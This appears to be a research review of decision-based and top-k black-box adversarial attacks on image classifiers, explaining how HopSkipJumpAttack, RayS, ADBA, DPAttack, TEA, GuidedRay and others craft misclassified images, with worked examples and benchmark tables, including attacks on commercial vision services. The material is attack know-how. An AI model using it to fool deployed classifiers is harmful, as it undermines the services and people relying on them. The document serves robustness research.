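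Even in the second case, the rank has to vary between copies. If "sports car" is third in all 50, S is exactly 2 and has no slope, so the attacker knows the target is close to the top but not how to bring it closer.

How often the rank varies depends on μ, the strength of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues used 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the 268,203 colour values of their pictures, this moves a copy by about 0.3 in straight-line distance. Nearly all of that movement is sideways, though, because random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. Towards the nearest point where two classes swap places, a copy typically moves only about 0.0006. If the surface where they swap is roughly flat and lies at distance d, the share of copies that cross it is approximately

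Φ(−√3 × d / μ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 0.001, half of the copies cross when d = 0, about 4% when d = 0.001, and about 0.03% when d = 0.002. At that last distance, 50 copies would almost certainly all return the same rank. Chen and colleagues derive a similar limit for HopSkipJumpAttack, in which the chance of crossing the decision boundary falls off just as steeply with distance.

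Stronger noise reaches pictures further away, but it makes nearby pictures harder to tell apart. A practical reason to use stronger noise is that an ordinary 8-bit image file stores colour in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so a service that accepts only such files would round away most of the published noise.

### Untargeted attacks

Ranks help less when the attacker will accept any wrong class. The true class, "redshank", stays in first place until the attack succeeds, so its rank gives the attacker no more information than a yes-or-no answer. If the classifier ranks another class first for one of the noisy copies, and that copy is within the perturbation limit, the copy is already an adversarial example.

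The list does reveal the runner-up, here "ruddy turnstone", which is probably the easiest class to reach. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* compared choices of target class on 100 images. The attack succeeded on every image, after an average of 1.02 queries, when the target was the runner-up, and on 97% of images, after an average of 2.20 queries, when it was the least likely class. The gap is small because that attack relies mainly on surrogate models, which would often reveal the runner-up anyway.

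An attacker who knows the runner-up still can't see progress towards it in the ranked list. "Ruddy turnstone" starts second and stays second until it ranks first, unless another class overtakes it. Its score may rise from 0.08 to 0.40 while the list stays the same.

Ranks are more useful if the attack starts with a heavily altered picture that the classifier already gets wrong, and then reduces the change. The correct label, "redshank", may rank fourth for one such picture and second for another. The first picture can probably be moved further back towards the original and still be misclassified. HopSkipJumpAttack starts this way, but it counts both pictures simply as successes.

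Ranks can also measure an attacker's progress when the goal is stricter, such as pushing the true class out of the top five altogether. If the service lists five labels, the attacker can watch "redshank" fall from first to fifth before it disappears. The untargeted attack by Reza and colleagues has this goal when K is 5, but it works from full scores.

### Later attacks

No later attack on ordinary classifiers appears to use the ranks. Nearly all the query-based attacks in the survey by Suya and colleagues assume either full scores or the top label alone. Among the newest work, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* all use only the top label.

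Attacks that use only the top label are usually justified as realistic. The paper on ray search argues that cloud vision services and biometric systems often reveal only their final decision. Such an attack also works on services that return more labels, but it ignores the extra ones. Google Cloud Vision returned up to ten labels in tests by Ilyas and colleagues, so the attack would ignore as many as nine.

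Attacks on image search, such as *QAIR* (2021), use ranked results as feedback. Among attacks on classifiers, the most similar ones target multi-label models, which give one picture several labels, such as "person", "dog" and "sofa". These models return every label whose score passes a threshold, so the attacker sees an unordered set.

*Multilabel Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Only With Predicted Labels* (Kong, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced two attacks that use only the predicted labels. ML-BA adapts an older attack on single-label classifiers. ML-LBA uses differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly combines candidate solutions and keeps the better ones. *A comprehensive transplanting of black-box adversarial attacks…* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adapted eight more attacks, five of which use only labels.

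In the most recent example, *MLA-CoE*, Chen, Diao and colleagues (2026) describe research on this setting as relatively scarce. They aim to hide one label and leave the others in place, for example to remove "dog" while keeping "person" and "sofa".

At the start, the attack does use the contents of the label set. The attacker runs an object detector locally to find the dog, then blurs that part of the picture. If "person" has also disappeared from the answer, the attacker restores the part that shows the person. If no label has disappeared, the attacker blurs the whole picture and pastes in patches that show the objects to keep. With only a yes-or-no answer, the attacker could not tell these two failures apart.

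After that, the search treats every answer as a yes or no. It tries to undo as much of the change as possible, and it gives each candidate picture the following value, where lower is better:

- the size of the remaining change, if the label set is exactly the one the attacker wants
- infinity, if the label set differs in any way

A candidate that has lost only "sofa" therefore gets the same value as one in which all three labels are wrong. Counting the correct labels would give a graded measure, much like R, but the search hardly needs one because it starts from a picture that already works and can discard any candidate that fails.

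All three attacks used the same starting method and had a limit of 10,000 queries. The tests covered two models and 100 photographs from each of two collections.

| Model and photographs | MLA-CoE | ML-LBA | ML-BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-GCN, VOC 2007 | 81% | 41% | 22% |
| ML-GCN, VOC 2012 | 91% | 51% | 35% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2007 | 66% | 33% | 14% |
| ML-LIW, VOC 2012 | 73% | 30% | 21% |

The three attacks receive the same label sets, so their results differ because of how they search. In the first row, a better search method raised the success rate from 22% to 81%.

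## How do attacks manage with only a yes-or-no answer?

Slight changes to the redshank photograph rarely change a yes-or-no answer. Attacks that use this feedback therefore start from a picture that already meets the goal, however different it looks, and move it towards the redshank photograph for as long as the answer stays "yes". The attacker has a picture that meets the goal almost from the start, but may run out of queries before it comes within the perturbation limit.

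A targeted attack can start from any photograph that the classifier labels "sports car". For an untargeted attack, which needs no second photograph, HopSkipJumpAttack blends the redshank photograph with random noise and raises the share of noise until the classifier gets the picture wrong. (One sentence in the paper by Chen and colleagues swaps these two starting points, but the paper's description of the experiments gives them correctly.) A targeted attack has to move the image further and reach one particular label, so a query budget that is ample for an untargeted attack can be far too small for a targeted one.

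Several of the papers measure the change by its ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between two pictures, instead of by the largest change to any colour value. In a 224-by-224-pixel picture, an ℓ2 distance of 10 means a typical colour value has changed by about 6.6 on the scale from 0 to 255.

### A binary search by hand

Most of these attacks use binary search to find the decision boundary. Suppose the attacker blends the two photographs, and the classifier labels the blend "sports car" whenever the sports car's share is at least 0.64. The attacker starts out knowing only that a share of 1 succeeds and a share of 0 fails, and repeatedly tries the midpoint of the remaining range.

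| Query | Share of sports car | Answer | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | yes | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | no | 0.625 and 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.6875 | yes | 0.625 and 0.6875 |
| 5 | 0.65625 | yes | 0.625 and 0.65625 |
| 6 | 0.640625 | yes | 0.625 and 0.640625 |
| 7 | 0.6328125 | no | 0.6328125 and 0.640625 |

Seven queries shrink the range to 1/128 of its original width. The attacker keeps the upper end, 0.640625, because that blend succeeded. Ten queries would shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width, and twenty to about a millionth. Each query yields close to one bit of information because the two answers are about equally likely.

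The result is still a blend that is 64% sports car. A binary search finds where one straight line crosses the boundary, and the attacker then has to find a point on the boundary closer to the redshank photograph.

### A random walk along the boundary

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced Boundary Attack, the first attack using only yes-or-no answers that was effective against ImageNet classifiers. It works by trial and error, in rounds of two steps each.

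1. The attacker moves the current picture a short way in a random direction, then adjusts it so that its distance from the redshank photograph stays the same. If the classifier no longer gives the answer the attacker wants, the attacker discards the move.
2. If the sideways move succeeds, the attacker takes a small step towards the redshank photograph and queries again. If this also succeeds, the new picture replaces the old one.

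The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. About half of its random sideways moves should succeed near a boundary that is roughly flat. If far fewer succeed, the moves are too long for the boundary to look flat, so the attack shortens them; it lengthens them if half or more succeed. It adjusts the inward steps in a similar way, and the attack ends when those steps have shrunk almost to zero.

The final pictures were about as good as those from white-box attacks, which have full access to the model. On ResNet-50, the untargeted version's median change to the picture was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack and slightly larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box attack. But it used about 1.2 million queries per picture, averaged over 20 pictures, while DeepFool used 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

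An attacker who only needs the change to be too small to notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a picture of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly looked like a cat, but the classifier still labelled it a Dalmatian.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two Clarifai services, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. Both services returned confidence scores, but the attack didn't use them. It needs only a yes-or-no answer about whether a picture succeeds, so it works with any definition of success, including one where the original class must drop out of the top five. The changes to the pictures were mostly larger than those needed to fool the ImageNet classifiers, and some left slightly noticeable noise.

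### Estimating a gradient from successes and failures

Boundary Attack discards failed moves, so it gets little information from them. HopSkipJumpAttack uses both answers. If a random change makes the picture fail to fool the classifier, the opposite change probably makes it succeed, so a failure helps show which direction to move as much as a success does.

1. A binary search between the current picture and the redshank photograph finds a picture x just on the successful side of the boundary.
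2. The attacker makes B slightly changed copies of x, each in a random direction u of length 1, and queries them all.
3. The attacker averages the directions, counting each success as +1 and each failure as −1. This gives the direction that leads most steeply away from the boundary and into the successful region.
4. The attacker moves x in that direction, and the next round begins.

The estimate in step 3 is

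g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) × uᵢ

where φ is +1 or −1 and δ is the size of the changes. The earlier example with two colour values shows how it works. The true gradient is again (2, −1), and x lies on the boundary.

| Direction u | Answer | φ × u |
|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.0) | yes | (1.0, 0.0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | yes | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | no | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (0.0, −1.0) | yes | (0.0, −1.0) |
| Average | | (0.55, −0.25) |

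The average points almost the same way as (2, −1), although the attacker has seen no scores. This close match is partly luck with only four directions, and a real picture has 150,528 colour values instead of two. HopSkipJumpAttack uses 100 directions in the first round and 100√t in round t, so it uses 500 in the twenty-fifth.

The size of the changes, δ, must be small, but not too small. Chen and colleagues prove that the average estimate approaches the true direction as δ shrinks towards zero, provided x lies exactly on the boundary. A binary search only gets close to the boundary, and if δ is smaller than the remaining gap, every copy succeeds and the attacker learns nothing. The attack therefore sets δ to the picture's distance from the original, measured before the binary search, divided by the number of colour values, and runs that search to very high precision. The paper's precision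 works out at about 26 queries per search for the ℓ2 norm and about 35 for the ℓ∞ norm.

Even then, more copies may fall on one side than on the other. HopSkipJumpAttack corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each φ. If 80 of 100 copies succeed, the average is 0.6, so each success counts as 0.4 and each failure as −1.6. The rarer answer gets the greater weight. (The formula then divides by B − 1 instead of B.)

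In step 4, the attacker first tries a step equal to the picture's current distance from the redshank photograph divided by √t. If the new picture fails, the attacker halves the step until one succeeds. The move takes the picture away from the boundary, so the next binary search can bring it back to the boundary at a point closer to the redshank photograph. Progress stops when the steepest direction lines up with the line from the redshank photograph to the picture, because no small move along the boundary then brings the picture closer to the photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to such a point if the attacker knows the exact gradient and divides the distance by t raised to a power strictly between 1/2 and 1. The attack itself uses the power 1/2, just outside that range.

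The version for the ℓ∞ norm uses only the signs of the estimate, as Ilyas and colleagues do with NES.

### How close HopSkipJumpAttack gets

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs from ten classes, with ResNet-50 as the target. They compared it with Boundary Attack and with Opt Attack, which Cheng, Le and colleagues introduced in 2018. These are the median distances from the original photograph in the untargeted tests, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

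| Untargeted attack | Norm | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ2 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt Attack | ℓ2 | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ∞ | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ∞ | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| Opt Attack | ℓ∞ | 0.287 | 0.271 | 0.248 |

HopSkipJumpAttack's median picture was within the usual perturbation limit of 8/255 (about 0.031) after 5,000 queries, and Boundary Attack's only after 20,000. HopSkipJumpAttack completes about five rounds in 1,000 queries, 16 in 5,000 and 42 in 20,000, because each round uses more queries than the last.

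The targeted versions started from a photograph of a randomly chosen target class.

| Targeted attack | Norm | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ2 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Opt Attack | ℓ2 | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | ℓ∞ | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ∞ | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
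| Opt Attack | ℓ∞ | 0.872 | 0.615 | 0.486 |

After 20,000 queries, the median picture from a targeted attack was still about three times as far from the original as the usual limit allows. In ℓ2 distance, it was further from the original than the median picture from an untargeted attack was after 1,000 queries.

Targeted attacks do much better on small pictures with few classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, the median ℓ∞ distance was 0.028 after 5,000 queries and 0.010 after 20,000. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends on the size of the picture and the smoothness of the boundary. They also note that a poorly chosen starting photograph can leave a targeted attack stuck.

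### Searching over directions

Another group of attacks always measures distance from the original redshank photograph. Let g(d) be the distance an attacker has to travel from that photograph in direction d before the classifier gives the wanted answer. These attacks look for the direction with the smallest g(d). Opt Attack does this using a binary search to measure g(d) for every direction it tries.

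*Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces most of those searches with single queries. Suppose the current direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 5. The attacker changes the direction slightly and queries the picture at a distance of 5 along the new direction. If that picture fools the classifier, the new direction reaches the boundary sooner; otherwise it is worse. The attacker learns only which direction is better, not by how much. According to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Sign-OPT typically tests 200 random changes, averages them with a minus sign on those that made the direction worse, and adjusts the direction accordingly. Sign-OPT needed five to ten times fewer queries than the best earlier attacks, which typically took more than 20,000 per picture.

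*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) also drops the averaging. It considers only directions in which every colour value moves by the same amount, some up and some down. White-box attacks with an ℓ∞ limit mostly end at such points, since there is little reason to leave part of the permitted change unused. A direction is then a list of 150,528 plus and minus signs, and the amount each value moves is the ℓ∞ distance.

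RayS starts with a positive change to every pixel, which brightens the whole picture. It flips the sign of the changes in one large block at a time, keeps each flip that brings the boundary closer, then repeats with blocks half the size. Large blocks work because neighbouring pixels tend to need changes of the same sign.

Before measuring a new direction, RayS makes a one-query check like Sign-OPT's. Suppose the best direction so far reaches the boundary at 0.40. The attacker flips the signs in the top half of the picture and queries it at 0.40. The answer is "redshank", so the attacker drops this direction after one query. Flipping the bottom half instead gives "ruddy turnstone" at 0.40. This direction is at least as good, and a binary search between 0 and 0.40 finds its boundary to within 0.001 in nine more queries. Poor directions, the great majority late in the attack, cost one query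 each. (In the published pseudocode, the two branches of the binary search are the wrong way round.)

Chen and Gu tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 0.05 and a maximum of 10,000 queries. That limit is about 13/255, which is looser than 8/255.

| Untargeted attack | ResNet-50: success rate | Median queries | InceptionV3: success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
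| RayS | 99.8% | 296 | 98.9% | 370 |
| Sign-OPT | 36.0% | 2,434 | 39.9% | 1,625 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 19.9% | 183 | 23.7% | 362 |
| Opt Attack | 14.2% | 656 | 21.9% | 1,674 |

The medians include only successful attacks, so HopSkipJumpAttack's low figures come from the roughly one-fifth of photographs that were easiest to attack. Sign-OPT was designed for the ℓ2 norm, which puts it at a disadvantage here.

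RayS also showed that less feedback can occasionally work better. Chen and Gu attacked five CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, with a limit of 0.031 and up to 40,000 queries. On three of them, RayS lowered accuracy more than white-box attacks did, and more than Square Attack, which uses scores. One of the three classified 69.0% of pictures correctly under Square Attack but 46.9% under RayS. On the other two, Square Attack did slightly better. Chen and Gu argue that RayS can do better because it measures progress directly, by the distance to the boundary, while attacks with scores follow a formula that only approximates progress and that some defences make misleading.

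SignFlip also works with signs, but starts from a picture that already fools the classifier. According to *RobustBlack* (2024), it repeatedly shrinks the change to the picture, then flips the signs of a small random selection of that change's entries to find a better adversarial example. It is designed for the ℓ∞ norm and depends on a good starting picture. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of Face Forgery Detection with Decision-based Black-box Attacks* (2023) attributes SignFlip's large improvement over earlier label-only attacks to these two steps.

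### Comparing directions without measuring them

RayS precisely measures the distance to the boundary in every direction that passes its check. Wang, Zuo and colleagues point out in *ADBA* (2025) that most of this precision is unnecessary, because to choose between two directions, the attacker only needs a distance at which one succeeds and the other fails.

Suppose the current best distance is 0.40, and two new directions reach the boundary at 0.31 and 0.23, though the attacker doesn't know these two distances. The attacker tries both directions at 0.40, where both succeed, then at 0.20, where both fail, and then at 0.30, where only the second succeeds. This shows that the second direction is better, after six queries. RayS would have checked and measured both directions, using about 20 queries.

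The number of queries needed to compare two directions depends on the distance at which the attacker tests them. If each direction has a probability a of succeeding at that distance, exactly one of the two succeeds with probability 2a(1 − a). This is largest when a is one half, so the best distance to test is the median of the likely boundary distances. Each test then has a one-half chance of telling the two directions apart, so the attacker needs two tests on average, or four queries, since each test takes two.

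ADBA-md, the version of ADBA that uses this rule, averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison in practice. The calculation assumes the two distances are independent, which may not be true. ADBA-md also abandons a pair after two queries if neither direction beats the current best.

Wang and colleagues' comparison of the four queries with about ten for a binary search in RayS overstates the saving. RayS uses only one query on a direction that fails its check, and each comparison in ADBA gives less information. In the example, ADBA records a distance of 0.30 for a direction whose true boundary is at 0.23, so it needs more rounds. The total number of queries is a fairer measure. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with a limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, ADBA-md averaged 686 queries and RayS 1,244. On each of six ImageNet classifiers, ADBA-md succeeded on at least 99.5% of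 1,000 photographs, with medians between 115 and 273 queries.

Chen and Gu reported that RayS needed an average of 574 queries on a ResNet-50 with the same limit and budget, fewer than ADBA-md needed in the later test. The photographs and the trained networks may have differed, so results from different papers are a poor basis for ranking attacks, even when the stated conditions match.

### A better first direction

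By 2025, untargeted attacks nearly always succeeded within 10,000 queries, and researchers turned to much smaller query limits. RayS and ADBA start by brightening the whole picture, which is a poor starting direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, from January 2026, introduced DPAttack, an untargeted attack that starts in a better direction.

DPAttack makes a better guess without any queries. It splits the picture into small blocks, often 8 by 8 pixels, and describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, much like JPEG. It then adds random noise to each pattern, with more noise for the patterns that vary most across the picture, and keeps the signs of the resulting changes. This assumes that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural photographs. The evidence is mixed. For ViT-B, the correlation between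 sensitivity and variation was 0.81 for brightness and higher for the two colour channels. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 for the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness.

The guess still works well on ResNet-50. The median distance to the boundary was 0.069 in DPAttack's first direction, compared with 0.533 in RayS's. For many photographs, DPAttack is already close to the limit of 0.05 before it starts searching.

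DPAttack then flips signs as ADBA does, but in groups that follow the starting pattern. Neighbouring colour values with the same sign stay together, so the attack works with about 6,000 to 20,000 groups instead of 150,528 separate values.

The following untargeted success rates on ResNet-50 all come from one test with 200 photographs and a limit of 0.05. In that test, DPAttack chooses its block size for each photograph, which takes about 15 queries.

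| Query budget | DPAttack | ADBA | RayS | HopSkipJumpAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 66.0% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| 500 | 92.0% | 87.5% | 70.5% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 20.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.0% |

With a fixed block size, DPAttack succeeded on 20.5% of the photographs within five queries, though the researchers picked that size because it had the best average results. DPAttack's advantage over ADBA was large at 50 queries and disappeared by 5,000.

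On Google Cloud Vision, with the same limit, DPAttack succeeded on every test photograph after an average of 19 queries, while ADBA succeeded on 53%. A classifier trained to resist adversarial examples was harder to fool. On one such ImageNet network, DPAttack had a success rate of 48.5% within 1,000 queries, and ADBA had 45.0%.

HopSkipJumpAttack's results in this table conflict with those in its own paper. Chen and colleagues found that half of their untargeted pictures were within 0.017 of the original after 5,000 queries. In this table, only 21% came within 0.05, a limit about three times as large. Chen and Gu measured 19.9% within 10,000 queries, and Wang and colleagues measured 12.7%. The choice of photographs is unlikely to explain such a large gap, and a difference in the software or its settings is more plausible. A large lead over HopSkipJumpAttack in a later paper may therefore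 be weak evidence of how well the new attack works.

### Recent targeted attacks

Targeted attacks have improved less. An attacker who wants the label "sports car" can't start by brightening the redshank photograph, because almost no simple change produces that label. The two most recent methods make better use of photographs of the target class.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, from May 2025, describes an attack called TEA. It starts from the sports car photograph and assumes that the classifier recognises the car largely by its outlines. TEA finds the edges with a standard filter and mostly leaves them alone while it moves the smoother areas towards the redshank photograph. When this fails, it continues with small square patches, one at a time, until 25 attempts in a row bring no improvement. It then runs CGBA-H, an older attack that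 follows the shape of the boundary, on the resulting picture.

In one example, TEA altered a photograph of a bee-eater to bring it closer to one of a spoonbill, another bird, and removed about 20% of the distance between the two in its first 15 queries. HopSkipJumpAttack would have used 100 queries on its first gradient estimate alone.

The tests used 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, four classifiers and the ℓ2 norm, and concentrated on budgets under 1,000 queries. They had no fixed perturbation limit and instead defined success as reducing the distance between the two photographs by a given percentage, so the success rates aren't comparable with those of other attacks. TEA needed 251 queries on average for a 60% reduction, compared with 845 for the next best method, AHA.

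That figure probably refers to a reduction to 60% of the original distance. On ResNet-50, the median distance was at least 92.8 at the start, and TEA had only brought it down to 53.0, or 57% of that, after 300 queries. After 1,000 queries it was still 41.1, which means that a typical colour value differed from the redshank photograph by about 27 on the scale from 0 to 255, enough for a person to see. TEA mainly speeds up the early part of the attack. When CGBA-H took over from TEA, the distance fell to 18.3 after 5,000 queries and 4.0 after 20,000, but CGBA-H alone reached 4.2 in the same 20,000.

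HopSkipJumpAttack again did far worse than in its own paper. Its median distance after 20,000 queries on ResNet-50 was 79.6, whereas Chen and colleagues reported 10.95.

GuidedRay, from September 2026, adapts RayS to targeted attacks. It subtracts the redshank photograph from a sports car photograph and keeps only the sign of each difference, which gives a direction RayS can use. Discarding the sizes of the differences loses much of the information, so this direction often never reaches "sports car". Yuan and colleagues tested 5,000 ImageNet photographs and found that such directions reached the target class in 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% for directions from a photograph of some other class.

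GuidedRay therefore makes many versions of the sports car photograph by rotating it, cropping it, shifting its colours or adding noise. Each version gives a direction, which GuidedRay tests with a single query at a distance equal to the typical difference between that version and the redshank photograph. In a separate experiment on ImageNet, sets of 200 very different directions contained at least one that reached the target class in 55% of trials, compared with 6% for the directions RayS would try. Once one query succeeds, GuidedRay uses a binary search to find the boundary in that direction and continues as RayS does.

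The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the classifier DenseNet-121. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.2, or 51 on the scale from 0 to 255, which allows clearly visible changes.

| Targeted attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuidedRay, 30 photographs of the target class | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |
| GuidedRay, one photograph | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
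| HopSkipJumpAttack | 15.0% | 18.3% | 25.5% | 35.5% |
| Sign-OPT | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| RayS | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This time, HopSkipJumpAttack's result is consistent with the attack's original paper. Chen and colleagues found a median distance of 0.219 for targeted attacks after 5,000 queries, so slightly fewer than half of their pictures would have been within 0.2.

Yuan and colleagues use k for the number of example photographs, which is easy to confuse with the k in top-k feedback. With k = 30, the attacker has 30 photographs of sports cars, and the classifier still returns only its top label. Using 30 photographs instead of one nearly doubled the success rate at 5,000 queries, so an attacker may get help more easily from an image search than from a longer answer by the classifier.

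On CIFAR-10, where the limit was a much stricter 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded in 81.0% of targeted attacks within 5,000 queries, compared with 69.5% for Bounce, the next-best method. Against CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, GuidedRay's success rate fell to 5.7%, and no other method exceeded 1.3%.

### Attacks with extra knowledge

Some attacks that see only labels also use the attacker's own model. SQBA, Prior-OPT and Prior-Sign-OPT use gradients from a surrogate model to choose better directions. DEAL trains a model in advance to predict how decision boundaries behave. Yuan and colleagues left all four out of their comparison because the other attacks don't use an extra model. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that surrogate-guided attacks become much less effective when the surrogate and the target have different designs,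 such as a convolutional network and a transformer.

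## Which kind of feedback needs fewer queries on the same task?

Researchers usually compare a new attack with others that receive the same kind of feedback, so few experiments show how many queries more detailed feedback saves. The main exception is a 2018 experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues ran attacks with three kinds of feedback on the same task. The attack that saw scores for all 1,000 classes needed by far the fewest queries. The other two saw only the top class, so the experiment did not test top-k lists of intermediate length, such as five or ten classes.

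### One task, three kinds of feedback

The task was a targeted attack on InceptionV3 that could change each colour value by at most 0.05, with a randomly chosen target class for each photograph. Each attack used the same settings for every photograph and ran until it succeeded or reached a high cap on queries.

| What the attacker sees | Photographs | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
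| All 1,000 scores | 1,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 1,000 | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 100 | 90% | 2.7 million |

In the last two rows, k was 1, although the labels Ilyas and colleagues use, "partial-information" and "label-only", also cover longer lists. The figure of 2.7 million queries is therefore for an attack with binary feedback, not a ranked list.

The gap between 93.6% and 90% could be due to chance, because the lower figure is based on only 100 photographs and has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The gap in queries is far too large to be due to chance.

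The median number of queries was 4.3 times higher when the attacker saw only the top score instead of all 1,000. The attack procedure also changed, because without the other 999 scores the attacker had to start from a photograph of the target class and move toward the original picture in small steps. Some of the extra queries may come from that particular procedure, and a better one might need fewer with the same feedback.

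Removing the last score multiplied the median number of queries by another 54. The two attacks differ mainly in how many queries they need for each gradient estimate. The attack with the score needs 50, while the attack without it needs 2,500 because it has to average over 50 noisy copies of each picture. Dividing the medians by these numbers gives about 990 gradient estimates with the score and 1,080 without it, so both attacks took roughly the same number of steps.

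Most of the 54-fold gap therefore comes from the researchers' choice to use 50 copies. If 20 had worked as well, the gap would have been closer to 20-fold. Fewer copies would make each estimate less reliable and might add steps, but Ilyas and colleagues report no tests with other numbers of copies.

### Ten scores instead of one

Only the 2017 version of the same work has a list of moderate length. In that version, Ilyas and colleagues gave the attacker ten scores, and the attack's mean query count was 4.2 times that of the full-score attack. The 2018 attack used one score, and its median query count was 4.3 times that of the full-score attack. The nine extra scores therefore seem to have saved very few queries.

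This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of k. A longer list might mainly help with the hardest photographs, where the target keeps dropping out of first place. That would lower the mean but leave the median almost unchanged. Neither version reports both the mean and the median. The success rate was slightly higher with ten scores (95.5%) than with one (93.6%), but chance would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time.

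### A better method with the same feedback

The figure of 2.7 million queries was soon out of date as a measure of how many queries binary feedback requires. In 2019, Chen and colleagues compared HopSkipJumpAttack with the label-only attack, which they call Limited Attack. In their setting, the attacker sees only the predicted label, so k was again 1. Both attacks had the same feedback, so any difference between them comes from the method.

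The comparison covered only targeted attacks with the ℓ∞ norm, the setting for which Ilyas and colleagues built Limited Attack. Every attack had the same target class and starting photograph, and could use up to 25,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report that HopSkipJumpAttack used queries more efficiently than Limited Attack. They plotted the results for Limited Attack but left them out of their table of median distances.

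The cap nearly decided the outcome in advance. With the settings published in 2018, Limited Attack spends 2,500 queries on each gradient estimate, so 25,000 queries pay for ten. It reduces the permitted distance by 0.001 after each one. Starting from 0.5, it would end at about 0.49. HopSkipJumpAttack gets through about 48 gradient estimates with the same number of queries, and its steps are not tied to such a slow schedule. (Chen and colleagues used the settings suggested in the published code, which may differ somewhat from those in the paper.)

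On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack's median distance in targeted attacks was 0.091 after 20,000 queries. That distance is almost twice the limit of 0.05, and the classifier is different, but 20,000 queries is less than 1% of 2.7 million. A change of method, without better feedback, had removed much of the apparent need for extra queries when the attacker can't see the score.

### An attack that does better by ignoring the score

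In their survey, Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks by the feedback the attacker receives and the data the attacker already holds. Of the six categories for top-k scores, five are empty and the sixth contains only the attack by Ilyas and colleagues. Some services nevertheless return many scores. For example, Clarifai's models returned scores for up to 200 classes.

To find out whether the empty cells were an oversight, Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack, one of the best attacks that use full scores. Square Attack changes a random square of the picture and keeps the change if the scores move in the attacker's favor. The adapted version starts from a photograph of the target class, as Ilyas and colleagues do, and brings it closer to the original picture while keeping the target class in the top k.

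The direct adaptation worked badly. The older attack uses a fixed threshold to decide when to reduce the distance, and the same rule made Square Attack even less effective. Suya and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten attempts in a row fail to produce a useful picture at a smaller distance.

They then compared three targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries:

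- the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues, which uses the top label and its score
- the adapted Square Attack, which uses the same information
- SignFlip, which uses only the top label

The adapted Square Attack clearly beat the 2018 attack as the number of queries grew. SignFlip mostly beat both, although it used less information. Suya and colleagues later summarized the work more mildly, writing that the adaptation failed to outperform attacks with less feedback "in some settings".

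The paper plots success rate against the number of queries and gives only a few numbers in its text. Within 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on 20% of images, while attacks that used full scores succeeded on nearly all. The adapted Square Attack had a success rate of over 30%, but the text doesn't state the number of queries.

That figure fits the earlier results better if it also refers to 10,000 queries, in which case the adaptation was ahead of label-only attacks at that point and SignFlip overtook it elsewhere. If it refers to 100,000, it is surprisingly low, because the 2018 attack originally succeeded on about 47% of photographs within 49,624 queries.

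Suya and colleagues explain the result by noting that SignFlip keeps the target class in first place throughout and disregards the score. They argue that methods for full scores are hard to adapt to top-k scores because these methods depend on information that top-k feedback omits. Methods for labels work with top-k feedback because it includes everything they need, but nobody knows how much using the score could improve them. The researchers made preliminary attempts to add the score and found that it was not straightforward.

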